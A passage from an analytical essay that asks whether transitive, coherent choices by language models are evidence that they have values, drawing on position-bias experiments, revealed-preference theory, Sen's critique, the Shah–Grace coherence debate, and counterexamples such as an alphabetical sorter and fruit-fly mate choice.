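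But a program can also answer without considering the content by always answering "1", the option listed first. Suppose a researcher lists the seven wrongs and, in each question, puts the one higher on the list first. The program will then choose each wrong over everything below it on the list. Its choices form a perfect ranking and pass all three standards. If the researcher swaps the options in every question, the program will produce the reverse ranking and pass again.

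Some of the real results come close to this. In the fifth block, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked a man whipping his pony as the worst of the seven wrongs and a coach celebrating with the team that had just beaten his own as the least bad. With the options swapped, it ranked the coach as the worst and the man with the pony as the least bad.

| Place | Original order | Options swapped |
|---|---|---|
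| 1 (worst) | Physical care | Loyalty |
| 2 | Sanctity | Authority |
| 3 | Emotional care | Fairness |
| 4 | Liberty | Emotional care |
| 5 | Fairness | Liberty |
| 6 | Authority | Sanctity |
| 7 | Loyalty | Physical care |

Swapping the order of the options reversed Gemini's choice in 20 of the 21 pairs, which means it favoured the same position both times. Yet neither ranking contains a cycle. Llama 4 in the same block and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in the first block also reversed 20 of 21 pairs. For these sets, transitivity is almost no evidence of which options the model prefers.

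Across all models and blocks, swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of 30 cases. That count includes small changes, such as the one in GPT-5.2's first block, where only sanctity and authority traded fifth and sixth place. In 8 of the 30 cases, a single ranking fit the model's choices in one order, but no ranking fit them in the other. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks.

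The low figure for mixtures also needs care. If x ranks above y in 99 per cent of the rankings in a mixture, and y ranks above z in 99 per cent, then x must rank above z in at least 98 per cent of them. In general,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

A model with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 breaks this rule because the sum is 1.03, even though it follows one ranking at least 95 per cent of the time. Llama 4's only decisive set failed the mixture test, so we can't treat 13 passes out of 60 as a measure of disorder.

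### What averaging hides and what it reveals

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's twelve sets, a common practice in studies of this kind. Four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture standards on their averages, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its average despite failing it in all twelve individual sets, which the researchers call an aggregation artefact.

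Averaging over both orders of the options can remove cycles. Suppose that with one order a model prefers x to y with probability 0.9, y to z with 0.6, and x to z with only 0.4, which is a cycle. With the other order the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.9, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. The averages are 0.6, 0.525 and 0.65, which fit the ranking x, y, z. If the probabilities for both orders pass the mixture test, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. The always-"1" program passes both standards after averaging. Its probabilities all become 0.5, which meets the weak standard as a seven-way tie and the mixture standard as an equal mixture of one ranking and its reverse.

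Wasson and colleagues also say that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. In their tables, this is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders.

Averaging over the two presentation orders is still sensible, because it cancels the effect of position and leaves the effect of content. For Llama 4, content had very little effect. Only 14 of 420 triples (3 per cent) formed cycles in its separate sets, but 11 of 35 (31 per cent) did in the average, slightly more than expected from coin flips. Position probably produced much of the consistency in the separate sets. Averaging over the six blocks is harder to defend, because the blocks contain different acts. Someone could judge every act consistently and still rank sanctity second in one block and fifth in another, depending on whether the act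 involves a corpse or a drunk man's proposition. The average would then describe a ranking of principles that the person never used.

### One noisy ranking or several?

Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle. Suppose a chooser has three rankings, from best to worst: water, library, parrot; library, parrot, water; and parrot, water, library. If it picks one at random before each answer, it will prefer water to the library, the library to the parrot, and the parrot to water, each two times in three. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox. Chawla and colleagues propose that language models work like a "parliament of thoughts", in which several internally consistent rankings jointly determine the answers.

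The study tested seven models that anyone can download, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. In two tasks, the models had to judge which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars). The other two tasks have correct answers, and the models had to pick the American city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair of items in a task, in both orders, with four wordings of the instructions and random letters as labels.

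The researchers first asked whether one ranking plus noise could account for the answers. If the noise is independent and of the same kind for every option, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever x beats y and y beats z at least half the time,

P(x over z) ≥ max( P(x over y), P(y over z) )

Among any three options, the comparison between the two furthest apart must be at least as one-sided as either of the other two. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the answers fell short of this and compared the shortfall with what a single noisy ranking would produce by chance. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was larger than chance could explain. This remained true when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed, so neither phrasing nor position accounts for it. The typical shortfall beyond chance varied greatly. It was about nine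 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas and about 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

Some violations are cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chooses to have the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Other violations may not be cycles, because strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when there is a single ranking. Suppose, in the Thurstone model, that clean water, a library and a parrot have mean scores of 4, 3 and 2. Water and the library each have a variance of 0.25, and the parrot, which the chooser rates less consistently, has a variance of 8.75. Then water beats the library 92 per cent of the time, the library beats the parrot 63 per cent of the time, and water beats the parrot 75 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92 per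 cent for the last comparison, so it is violated even though the options have a single ranking with no cycle.

Chawla and colleagues' result rules out only a single ranking whose noise is the same for every option, though they present it as ruling out any single noisy ranking. This matters for the dispute with Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted a model with a separate variance for each outcome.

Their own alternative extends the Bradley–Terry formula. Before each answer, the model draws ranking k with probability π(k). It then tosses a coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows that ranking's scores:

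P(x over y) = Σ π(k) · [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) · e^θₖ(x) / (e^θₖ(x) + e^θₖ(y)) ]

where the sum runs over up to five rankings. The coin toss is there because language models often decline to choose between two people in a moral dilemma, or state that they are picking at random. A forced choice turns such an answer into an apparent preference.

In most cases the mixture of rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The estimated number of rankings varied by task. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, it was nearly five for the moral dilemmas, but the method allows at most five and was reliable only up to four in trials on artificial data.

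But Gemma 4 fails the transitivity test on the moral dilemmas even though the mixture analysis finds a single ranking there, so something other than a mixture must cause at least some of the violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like several rankings, and that no independent evidence yet confirms the rankings they infer. They also didn't compare the mixture with the obvious alternative, a single ranking with unequal variances.

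Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. In the study's factual tasks, two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, place it third, close behind New York. The dominant ranking places it forty-first. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but they attribute the multiple rankings in the moral task to a plurality of values. The statistical pattern is the same in both, and we know the model is mistaken about Denver only because there is a right answer. Inconsistent answers about whom to sacrifice could come from competing values or from the same sort of confusion.

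### Portfolios, position and irrelevant options

In at least one stricter test, language models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. For *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies). One question offered a choice between a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and a return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The models answered with a single token and without reasoning. They also respected dominance, choosing an investment over another when it had both a higher return and a lower risk.

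The models scored lowest on two other tests. In the first, labels A and B both describe the same investment, so each should receive half the probability. Buchanan and Foster score this as 1 minus the gap between the two probabilities as a share of their total, so a model that splits its answers 80 to 20 gets 0.4. In the second, they add a third investment that is worse than the other two on both return and risk, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. If the odds move from 3:1 to 1:1, the score is 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Position and the presence of a worse third option both changed how strongly a model favoured one investment over another.

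The ranking mostly stayed the same, and Buchanan and Foster say that the instability appears in actual choices only when a model is close to indifferent. That helps to explain the other results. The choice between an asteroid impact and a kayak is not close, but choices between wrongs of similar severity or neighbouring steps on a ladder often are, and a small effect of position or phrasing is enough to reverse a close choice.

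Portfolios are also an unusually easy domain in which to be transitive, because two numbers describe each option completely. The researchers model the choices with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. In the example above, a chooser with β below about 1.67 takes the riskier investment and one with a higher β takes the safer one. Any system that applies such a formula, even roughly, will avoid cycles. There is no comparable formula for weighing ten minutes of happiness against an alligator. All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees, and Buchanan and Foster were able to give an open model a chosen level of risk aversion by further training.

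They also point out that sampling from a language model gives the same probabilities as adding random noise of a particular form to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Every language model therefore fits a random utility model within a single question, however it was trained. The empirical issue is whether the scores stay the same when the question changes.

Their completeness score is only the probability that the model answers with one of the options offered, so a high score shows that the model follows the format. Wasson and colleagues told models to reply with only a number, and occasionally found that Gemini gave some probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", though never more than 0.074 per cent.

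### How the results fit together

Wasson and colleagues list every cycle they found, which add up to 39 of the 2,100 triples in their 60 sets, or just under 2 per cent. That is slightly lower than the roughly 2.5 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues' figures imply for GPT-4o, even though the new test used closer comparisons and didn't pool the two orders. The studies differ widely only when whole sets are counted instead of single triples.

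| Study | What has to be free of error | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues (GPT-4o) | One triple | About 97.5% |
| Wasson and colleagues | One triple | 98.1% |
| Wasson and colleagues | All 35 triples in a set | 60% |
| Ajayi and colleagues | One direct comparison within a ladder | 97.3% |
| Ajayi and colleagues | All 42 direct comparisons within a ladder | 54% |
| Ajayi and colleagues | All six steps against a fixed statement | 59.5% |

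The appropriate unit depends on the claim. The single triple is a fair unit for testing whether a model's choices have far more order than chance would give them, and that claim stands. But a single cycle refutes the claim that the model has coherent preferences in the defined sense, however low the cycle rate is. Five hundred outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so even a cycle rate of 1 per cent would mean about 200,000 cycles. A utility function can still summarise such choices well without representing them exactly.

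The low rates can also mislead when position drives the answers, as the rankings from Gemini and Llama 4 show. Pooling answers from both orders of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, guards against this problem, but not against averaging over conditions in which the model has different rankings.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to other models, partly because the studies overlap little in what they tested. Wasson and colleagues queried GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, all without reasoning. They had to exclude Anthropic's Claude because its token probabilities aren't available. Chawla and colleagues used only small and medium-sized open models. Buchanan and Foster used models available in June 2026, again without reasoning. Only Ajayi and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on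 and off. Reasoning usually improved the scores, so results obtained without it may understate how consistent the same models are when they reason.

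## What can be inferred from consistent choices alone?

If a language model passed every one of these tests, with the options in both orders and without a single cycle, an observer would know that one ranking fits its answers. Since the 1930s, economists have asked what else an observer can infer from such a fit when she sees only choices, mostly in the case of consumer purchases. Their answers make up revealed-preference theory.

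### Baskets, prices and an axiom

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on prices and purchases alone, without assuming that buyers have a scale of utility in mind. If a buyer chooses one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's postulate, now known as the Weak Axiom, is that she never reveals the opposite preference.

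The Weak Axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it misses longer cycles. Suppose a buyer spends two coins a day on one piece of fruit. On Monday she buys an apple, though a pear costs only one coin. On Tuesday she buys a pear, though a quince costs one, and on Wednesday she buys a quince, though an apple costs one. If the third fruit costs three coins each day, she can't afford it, so no two of her purchases contradict each other, but all three together reveal a preference cycle. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of any length and showed that this stronger condition is enough for a utility function to exist.

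Samuelson and Houthakker reasoned about demand at every possible price, which nobody ever observes. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 applies to a finite list of purchases. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, set it out as follows. Let p_i be the prices on occasion i and x_i the basket bought, and write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. Then

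x_i R⁰ x_j if p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i (x_j cost no more than the basket she bought)

x_i P⁰ x_j if p_i·x_j < p_i·x_i (x_j cost less)

Let x_i R x_j mean that a chain of R⁰ steps leads from x_i to x_j. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is

if x_i R x_j, then not x_j P⁰ x_i

If a buyer's purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that x_i is at least as good as x_j, she must never have bought x_j when x_i was cheaper.

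For example, take a "pear basket" of two apples and four pears and an "apple basket" of four apples and two pears.

| Price of an apple, price of a pear | Cost of the pear basket (2, 4) | Cost of the apple basket (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2, 1 | 8 | 10 |

One buyer takes the pear basket at the first prices and the apple basket at the second. Each time she pays 10 when the other basket costs 8, so her choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which violates the axiom. A second buyer takes the apple basket at the first prices and the pear basket at the second. Her purchases satisfy the axiom because each time she pays 8 and the other basket costs 10.

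### What the theorem gives the observer

According to Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function fits them, meaning that each basket bought has the highest utility of any the buyer could have afforded. The proof turns the purchases into inequalities. A utility function fits if and only if there are numbers U_i, one for each basket, and positive numbers λ_i such that for every pair of occasions

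U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j)

For the first buyer, the inequalities require the apple basket's number to be at least 2λ₁ below the pear basket's and also at least 2λ₂ above it, which is impossible. For the second buyer, if we set both λs to 1, the inequalities require only that the two numbers differ by no more than 2.

Functions that fit the second buyer's purchases can rank the two baskets differently. One multiplies apples by pears, which gives both baskets 8, so she would be indifferent between them. Another takes the smaller of a + 2b − 7 and 2a + b − 8, for a apples and b pears, which gives the apple basket 1 and the pear basket 0. A mirror image of that function puts the pear basket ahead. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't show which basket she prefers, because each time she bought one, the other cost more than she spent.

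She may also be doing nothing that resembles maximising. At both sets of prices she spends four coins on apples and four on pears, so she may just split her money equally out of habit. At any prices, that habit leads to the same purchases as maximising the number of apples times the number of pears, so she will never violate the axiom. The theorem guarantees that a function fitting her choices exists, but not that anything in her corresponds to it.

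Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if purchases fit any utility function on which the buyer could always be made a little better off, they also fit a concave one, where extra units add less and less. Diminishing returns in a fitted curve may therefore come from the mathematics rather than from anything about the buyer.

Andrews proposes using theorems like Afriat's to test and train language models, because a researcher can check the axioms without knowing the right answers. But he notes that many utility functions may fit the same choices, and that the beliefs and utilities of a model that satisfies every axiom "could be arbitrary". He also notes that once a model's answers satisfy the axioms, the rationality standard requires nothing more of those answers. Checking the same answers for more kinds of consistency therefore can't show whether a consistent model has values.

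### How often would a random buyer pass?

A consistent record is poor evidence of anything if nearly every possible record is consistent. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a revealed-preference test by how often a buyer who chose at random would fail it. In the fruit example, suppose the buyer has 10 coins on each occasion and picks a random point on the line of baskets that cost exactly 10. She could also have afforded the baskets on one third of each line on the other occasion. She violates the axiom only if both purchases fall in those thirds, which happens one time in nine. A buyer with no preferences therefore passes 89 per cent of the time.

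More purchases make the test harder to pass, and more goods make it easier. In an example by Crawford and Tian with two purchases and two goods, 82 per cent of possible choices are consistent, and a third good raises the share to about 95 per cent. They prove that, under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A cycle always includes at least one step where the buyer could have afforded a basket at prices that were higher on average, so that basket must have been heavy in the few goods that were cheap at the time. This is common with two goods, but with twenty, spending on a random basket is spread over so many goods that the price differences nearly cancel out.

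Crawford and Tian simulated random buyers facing prices as varied as those in grocery records from Denver. With ten purchases, more than 90 per cent of the random buyers passed the consistency test once there were nine goods, and with fifty purchases, 95 per cent passed at twenty goods. Tests of stricter hypotheses ruled out more of them. With 24 goods and ten purchases, practically every random buyer fitted some utility function, but at most 7 per cent fitted one that treated the goods as six separate groups of four.

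Language models have done very well on tests of this kind. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. They scored its consistency by how far the budgets had to be shrunk before the violations disappeared. A perfect record scores 1, and the inconsistent fruit buyer scores 0.8 because each basket she turned down cost 80 per cent of what she spent. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. The choices involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for their purpose but expects more violations in richer settings. Given Crawford and Tian's result, those settings would have to include more choices, since adding goods alone would tend to hide violations.

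Unlike shopping choices, forced choices between pairs of outcomes are all direct comparisons, and the test's power to detect inconsistency depends on which pairs the researcher asks about. If the questions are A or B, B or C, and C or D, every possible set of answers fits a ranking. Adding A or D makes cycles possible, and 2 of the 16 possible sets of answers then fit no ranking. The experiment by Mazeika and colleagues used thousands of pairs, with so many possible cycles that answers chosen by coin flips would almost certainly fail the test. But the test cannot distinguish a system that cares about the outcomes from one that applies a fixed ordering for unrelated reasons, such as ranking outcomes by the length of their descriptions.

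### Consistent under which description?

To find a preference cycle, an observer has to decide when two options are the same. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices alone can't settle this. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused" and held that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

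One of Sen's examples is a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Judged by her choices alone, her preference between an apple and nothing changes when a second apple is added. This violates a standard condition, that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. Yet she isn't confused, because she likes apples but doesn't want to deprive the other guests, and taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

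Consistent choices can also misrepresent what a person wants, and a test that only compares her choices with one another can't detect this. For example, someone who misreads a form and marks her least favourite option every time will produce a transitive record, even though each choice is the opposite of the one she meant to make.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) replied to Sen by building norms into the theory. The observer specifies which options a norm rules out on each menu, then tests whether the chooser picks the best of what remains. The dinner guest passes this test if the observer includes the rule "never take the last one". The formal method therefore still works, but much of Sen's point also holds, because the observer must learn the norm from something other than a list of choices.

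An observer who can divide options as finely as she likes can explain away any inconsistency. Suppose a chooser picks clean water over the library, the library over the parrot, and the parrot over the water. The observer can treat "water when the alternative is a library" and "water when the alternative is a parrot" as different options, and split the library and the parrot the same way. Each option then appears in only one question, so the choices no longer form a cycle.

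Experiments on language models depend on decisions about what counts as part of an option. A program that always answers "1" is consistent if "being listed first" counts as part of the option, because it always chooses what comes first. Researchers treat position as irrelevant and combine the results from both orders, since they assume that nobody cares where an outcome appears on a page. This is a sensible assumption about what the chooser could want, but the researchers supply it themselves rather than infer it from the choices.

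### One pattern of choice, many minds

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against revealed-preference theory that people choose based on both their beliefs and their preferences, so an observer can't infer their preferences from their choices without already knowing their beliefs. Romeo, for example, drinks poison while Juliet is still alive. A life with her is still open to him, but nobody concludes that he preferred death to it, because he thought she was dead.

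Changing a menu can also change the chooser's beliefs. In a version of an example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want the frog's legs, but he takes them as a sign that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak well.

More choices don't always solve the problem. Suppose someone trades tickets that pay out if it rains tomorrow for tickets that pay out if it stays dry, and always treats one coin in the rain as worth two coins in dry weather. She may think that rain is twice as likely as dry weather and value a coin equally in both. Or she may think the chances are even and value a coin twice as much in the rain, when she will need a taxi. What drives her choices is probability multiplied by utility:

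- Rain likely, coins worth the same: 2/3 × 1 against 1/3 × 1, or 2 to 1.
- Even chances, coins worth double in the rain: 1/2 × 2 against 1/2 × 1, or 2 to 1.

The two explanations predict the same choice for every ticket she could be offered. Economists call this an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same. The usual solution is to assume that money is worth the same in every state of the world. Andrews explains that this assumption allows an exact test of whether someone's investments fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. He found no study that had applied the test to a language model.

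The dispute over GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives has the same structure, because the model's answers may reflect its beliefs about danger as well as how much it values the lives. Asking the model for its beliefs helps only if its choices depend on the beliefs it reports. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Yamin and colleagues asked language models for probabilities and found that these did not fully explain the models' decisions.

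### A utility function for a twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took the freedom to redescribe options as far as it will go. Some people concerned about AI had argued that a very intelligent system would avoid exploitable inconsistencies, would therefore act as if it maximised expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected to the last step. Take any system at all, and let its policy be the rule that fixes what it does after each possible history of the world. Now define

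U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, and no other policy does better. If an action could end the history early, the function must also give 0 at every step after the first deviation, so that the system can't gain by deviating to stay in existence. Shah gives examples of systems that maximise a utility function but are hard to see as wanting anything: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy.

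Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, condensed the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function does not imply that its behaviour is goal-directed.

Fernandez called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. The argument is sound, and it applies even to a system with cyclic preferences. A model whose preferences cycle among water, library and parrot gets the maximum score from a function that awards a point for each of its three answers. If a utility function may range over whole histories, some function fits every system, with or without values, so finding one that fits is no evidence that a system has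 values.

This result does not apply to the test used by Mazeika and colleagues. They give each outcome a single score, which must fit the model's choices between that outcome and every alternative, so a model can fail. Shah himself acknowledges that utility theory has more content when it applies to states of the world instead of histories, though he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would take that form.

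In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that Shah argues about logical implication, when probability is what matters. Even if coherence is compatible with every behaviour, it may make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Grace's other reply is that a creature is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, even though an observer can always invent preferences that would make the behaviour coherent. She imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for coming only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. If the program in fact favours gym membership, better membership and saving money, but weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it has wasted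 a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is true even though a function over histories could rate the same sequence as ideal.

Grace uses the example of two parked cars to illustrate that internal preferences can be real without showing in behaviour. The couple in one car are happy where they are, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

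Grace's distinction is a good one, but it can't support an inference from consistent choices to values, because it starts from a creature that already has preferences. She says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. In the online discussion of her essay, Richard Ngo objected that she had not explained what internal preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that they tend to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but that also describes behaviour. Her example of the cars counts against the inference too, because if two identical cars can hold a contented couple and a quarrelling one, a model's consistent answers could come from several conflicting rankings.

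Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. In the same discussion, Shah accepted that pressure towards coherence might make a system with weak goals pursue them more strongly, and said he had been disputing the inference from being intelligent to caring about anything at all. He thought it questionable "at best" whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things. A later summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), likewise limits the pressure to systems that are at least minimally goal-directed. Neither Shah nor Grace claims that coherence could give a goal to a system that has none.

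### Why a short ranking still counts for something

The inference from coherence to values has a better defence than Afriat's theorem. It starts from the weakest point of Shah's construction, which is that his function never predicts anything. The function needs a separate entry for every situation, so it is as long as the behaviour it describes, and an observer can fill in each entry only after seeing what the system does in that situation.

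Recording a choice between each pair of 500 ordinary outcomes takes 124,750 bits (yes-or-no digits) if the choices follow no pattern. A ranking that settles every pair takes about 3,770 bits, roughly 3 per cent as many. Hardly any of the possible sets of choices can be shortened in this way. When scores fitted to a small share of the pairs predict most of GPT-4o's choices on the rest, the observer has therefore learned something about the model that would not be true of every system.

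This also answers part of the worry about descriptions. "Clean water reaches a town" is a natural description of an outcome, unlike "water when the alternative is a parrot." An observer who fixes the list of outcomes beforehand, in plain words, can't explain away an inconsistency by redescribing them later. She may have chosen the wrong list, as Sen would warn, but then her predictions should be less accurate.

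The most likely explanation for successful prediction of a model's choices is that something in the model ranks outcomes and affects its answers across many different questions. Shah makes a related concession that if a system explicitly represents the utility function it maximises, the function must be fairly simple, and he would expect such a system to pursue goals most of the time. The probe that Mazeika and colleagues used can't show that a language model explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it.

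If a model had values, we would expect, among other things, to find a ranking of options that affects its answers. But the answers of a historian who ranks sacrifices to Jupiter without caring about Jupiter would be just as easy to compress, and an observer who had seen a few hundred of them could predict the rest.

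## Can a system choose coherently and have no values?

The historian who ranks sacrifices to Jupiter has values, though none of them concerns Jupiter. A coherent chooser that cared about nothing would refute the claim that having coherent preferences is all it takes to have values. To refute the claim that coherent preferences are evidence of values, a critic must also show that such choosers are common, or that a language model could easily be one.

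### A program that sorts by the alphabet

Suppose a program always picks the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet. It would rank these four outcomes in the order listed when offered them two at a time: "a library reopens", "a pet parrot arrives", "a town gets clean water" and "a train runs late". Its preferences are complete and transitive, because any set of different descriptions has an alphabetical order. They are stable, since repeating a question or swapping the options changes nothing. If the program scores the four outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1 and compares gambles by their average score, it also satisfies the expected-utility axioms. An even chance of the library or the late train averages 2.5, so the program takes that gamble over clean water, which scores 2.

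A defender of sufficiency can answer that preferences are about outcomes, however they are worded. "Clean water reaches a town" describes the same event as before but sorts below the late train, so the program's rankings contradict each other. Tests with reworded and translated questions, like those Mazeika and colleagues ran, would detect this. But a critic can fix the program by making it match each description to an entry in a standard catalogue of events and then sort the entries by title. It then gives the same answer in any wording or language, but still ranks a parrot above clean water.

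Monotonicity excludes the program only if an observer requires it in something that matters, such as wells or lives, and she has to decide what matters. If the catalogue spells out its numbers, "one new well" sorts before "seven parrots" but "two new wells" sorts after, so adding a second well makes the program switch to the parrots. That violates monotonicity in wells, but not in alphabetical position, which is all the program uses to choose. Having the observer decide what matters fits poorly with the psychological sense of "value", in which a system can care about worthless things, as a librarian might love alphabetical order for its own sake. The program satisfies the axioms without caring about the order it follows, because none of them requires caring.

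The defender can also accept the result and say that the program values whatever comes early in the alphabet. That keeps coherence sufficient for having values, but it makes the claim much less interesting. The claim that language models have values drew attention because it suggested that they have goals of their own, and on this view a sorting routine would have goals in the same sense.

### Random buyers with orderly averages

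The alphabetical program at least follows a rule, but the economist Gary Becker found order even in the purchases of buyers who follow none (*Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, 1962). *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) explains that he imagined impulsive consumers, who pick at random among the baskets that use up their budget, and inert consumers, who keep buying what they bought before for as long as they can afford it. When the price of a good rises, both groups buy less of it on average, just as they would if they were maximising utility.

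Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof for impulsive buyers. Suppose a buyer with income I spends a random share α of it on apples, at price p_x, and the rest on pears, at price p_y. She buys

x = αI / p_x apples and y = (1 − α)I / p_y pears.

To find her average purchases, replace α with its mean, ᾱ. The results are the quantities that a buyer would choose if she maximised

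U = x^ᾱ · y^(1−ᾱ)

If the random buyer has 10 coins and spends half of them on apples on average, it buys an average of 5 apples when an apple costs one coin and 2.5 when it costs two. These averages don't depend on how the shares spent on apples are distributed around their mean. The average purchases satisfy GARP, the axiom in Afriat's theorem, even though the buyer has no preferences.

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reasonably reply that it concerns the individual buyer, whose purchases will eventually contradict each other, rather than the average of many buyers. Becker's case also resembles the experiments on language models less than it first appears to. The order in his market comes from the budget, since a buyer who spends a given share of her income on apples gets fewer of them when they cost more. A forced choice between two outcomes has no prices, and pooled coin tosses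 don't produce a ranking, as the random program in Mazeika and colleagues' study showed.

The case shows that a utility function can predict averages well even when no individual maximises it. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments in which the alternative hypothesis was that buyers choose at random. It concludes that Becker's model leaves only weak support for the common defence of rational choice theory, which is that people behave as if they maximised utility.

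A small change makes a random buyer consistent as an individual. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) simulated 50,000 such buyers. For each of 50 occasions, the program draws prices for three goods and a random basket that uses up the budget. If the basket would create a GARP violation with the buyer's earlier purchases, the program draws another basket. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits any record that passes this check, and *GARP-EFM* describes the data as coming from utility-maximising agents. But the program used no utility function to generate the purchases, and if the first few draws had been different, a different function would have fitted the record.

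The defender can't object here that the order exists only on average. She might say that the buyer acquires a preference as it goes along, the way a judge who follows her own precedents acquires a doctrine. But a judge follows a precedent because she thinks its reasons apply to the new case. The program checks costs, and it would run the same way if the three goods were poisons. This is a clear counterexample to the constitutive claim. It is little evidence of how common such systems are, because someone had to build the filter on purpose.

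### Flies, fish and worms

Coherent choice also occurs in animals with simple nervous systems. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred lines, covering all 45 pairs of lines. Ten lines make 120 triples, and coin flips would leave about 75 per cent of them free of cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. With males of one wild-type strain, 95 per cent of triples were free of cycles, both in the first experiment and in a repeat. The figure was 99 per cent with males of a second strain and 100 per cent with blind males.

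If transitive choice is enough for having values, then fruit flies value some females above others, and the bar for having values is low. Many people would deny that flies have values and conclude that something more than transitivity is needed. But the experiment is weaker evidence of transitive choice in individual flies than the percentages suggest. Each male made only one choice, because mating experience might have changed his behaviour, so the transitive ranking describes the population, and no single fly was shown to have one. Arbuthnott and colleagues argue that the close match between two unrelated strains points to transitive preferences in individuals.

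It is also unclear whose preferences the experiment measured. The males' apparent choices correlated strongly (0.81) with how readily the females accepted courtship. A male that courted both females at random and mated with the first to accept would help produce the same ranking. To remove the females' influence, the researchers gave males a choice of two decapitated females and measured how long the males spent near each. In four of five pairs, the males tended to stay near the female from the line that had won in the main experiment, so male preference is probably part of the explanation.

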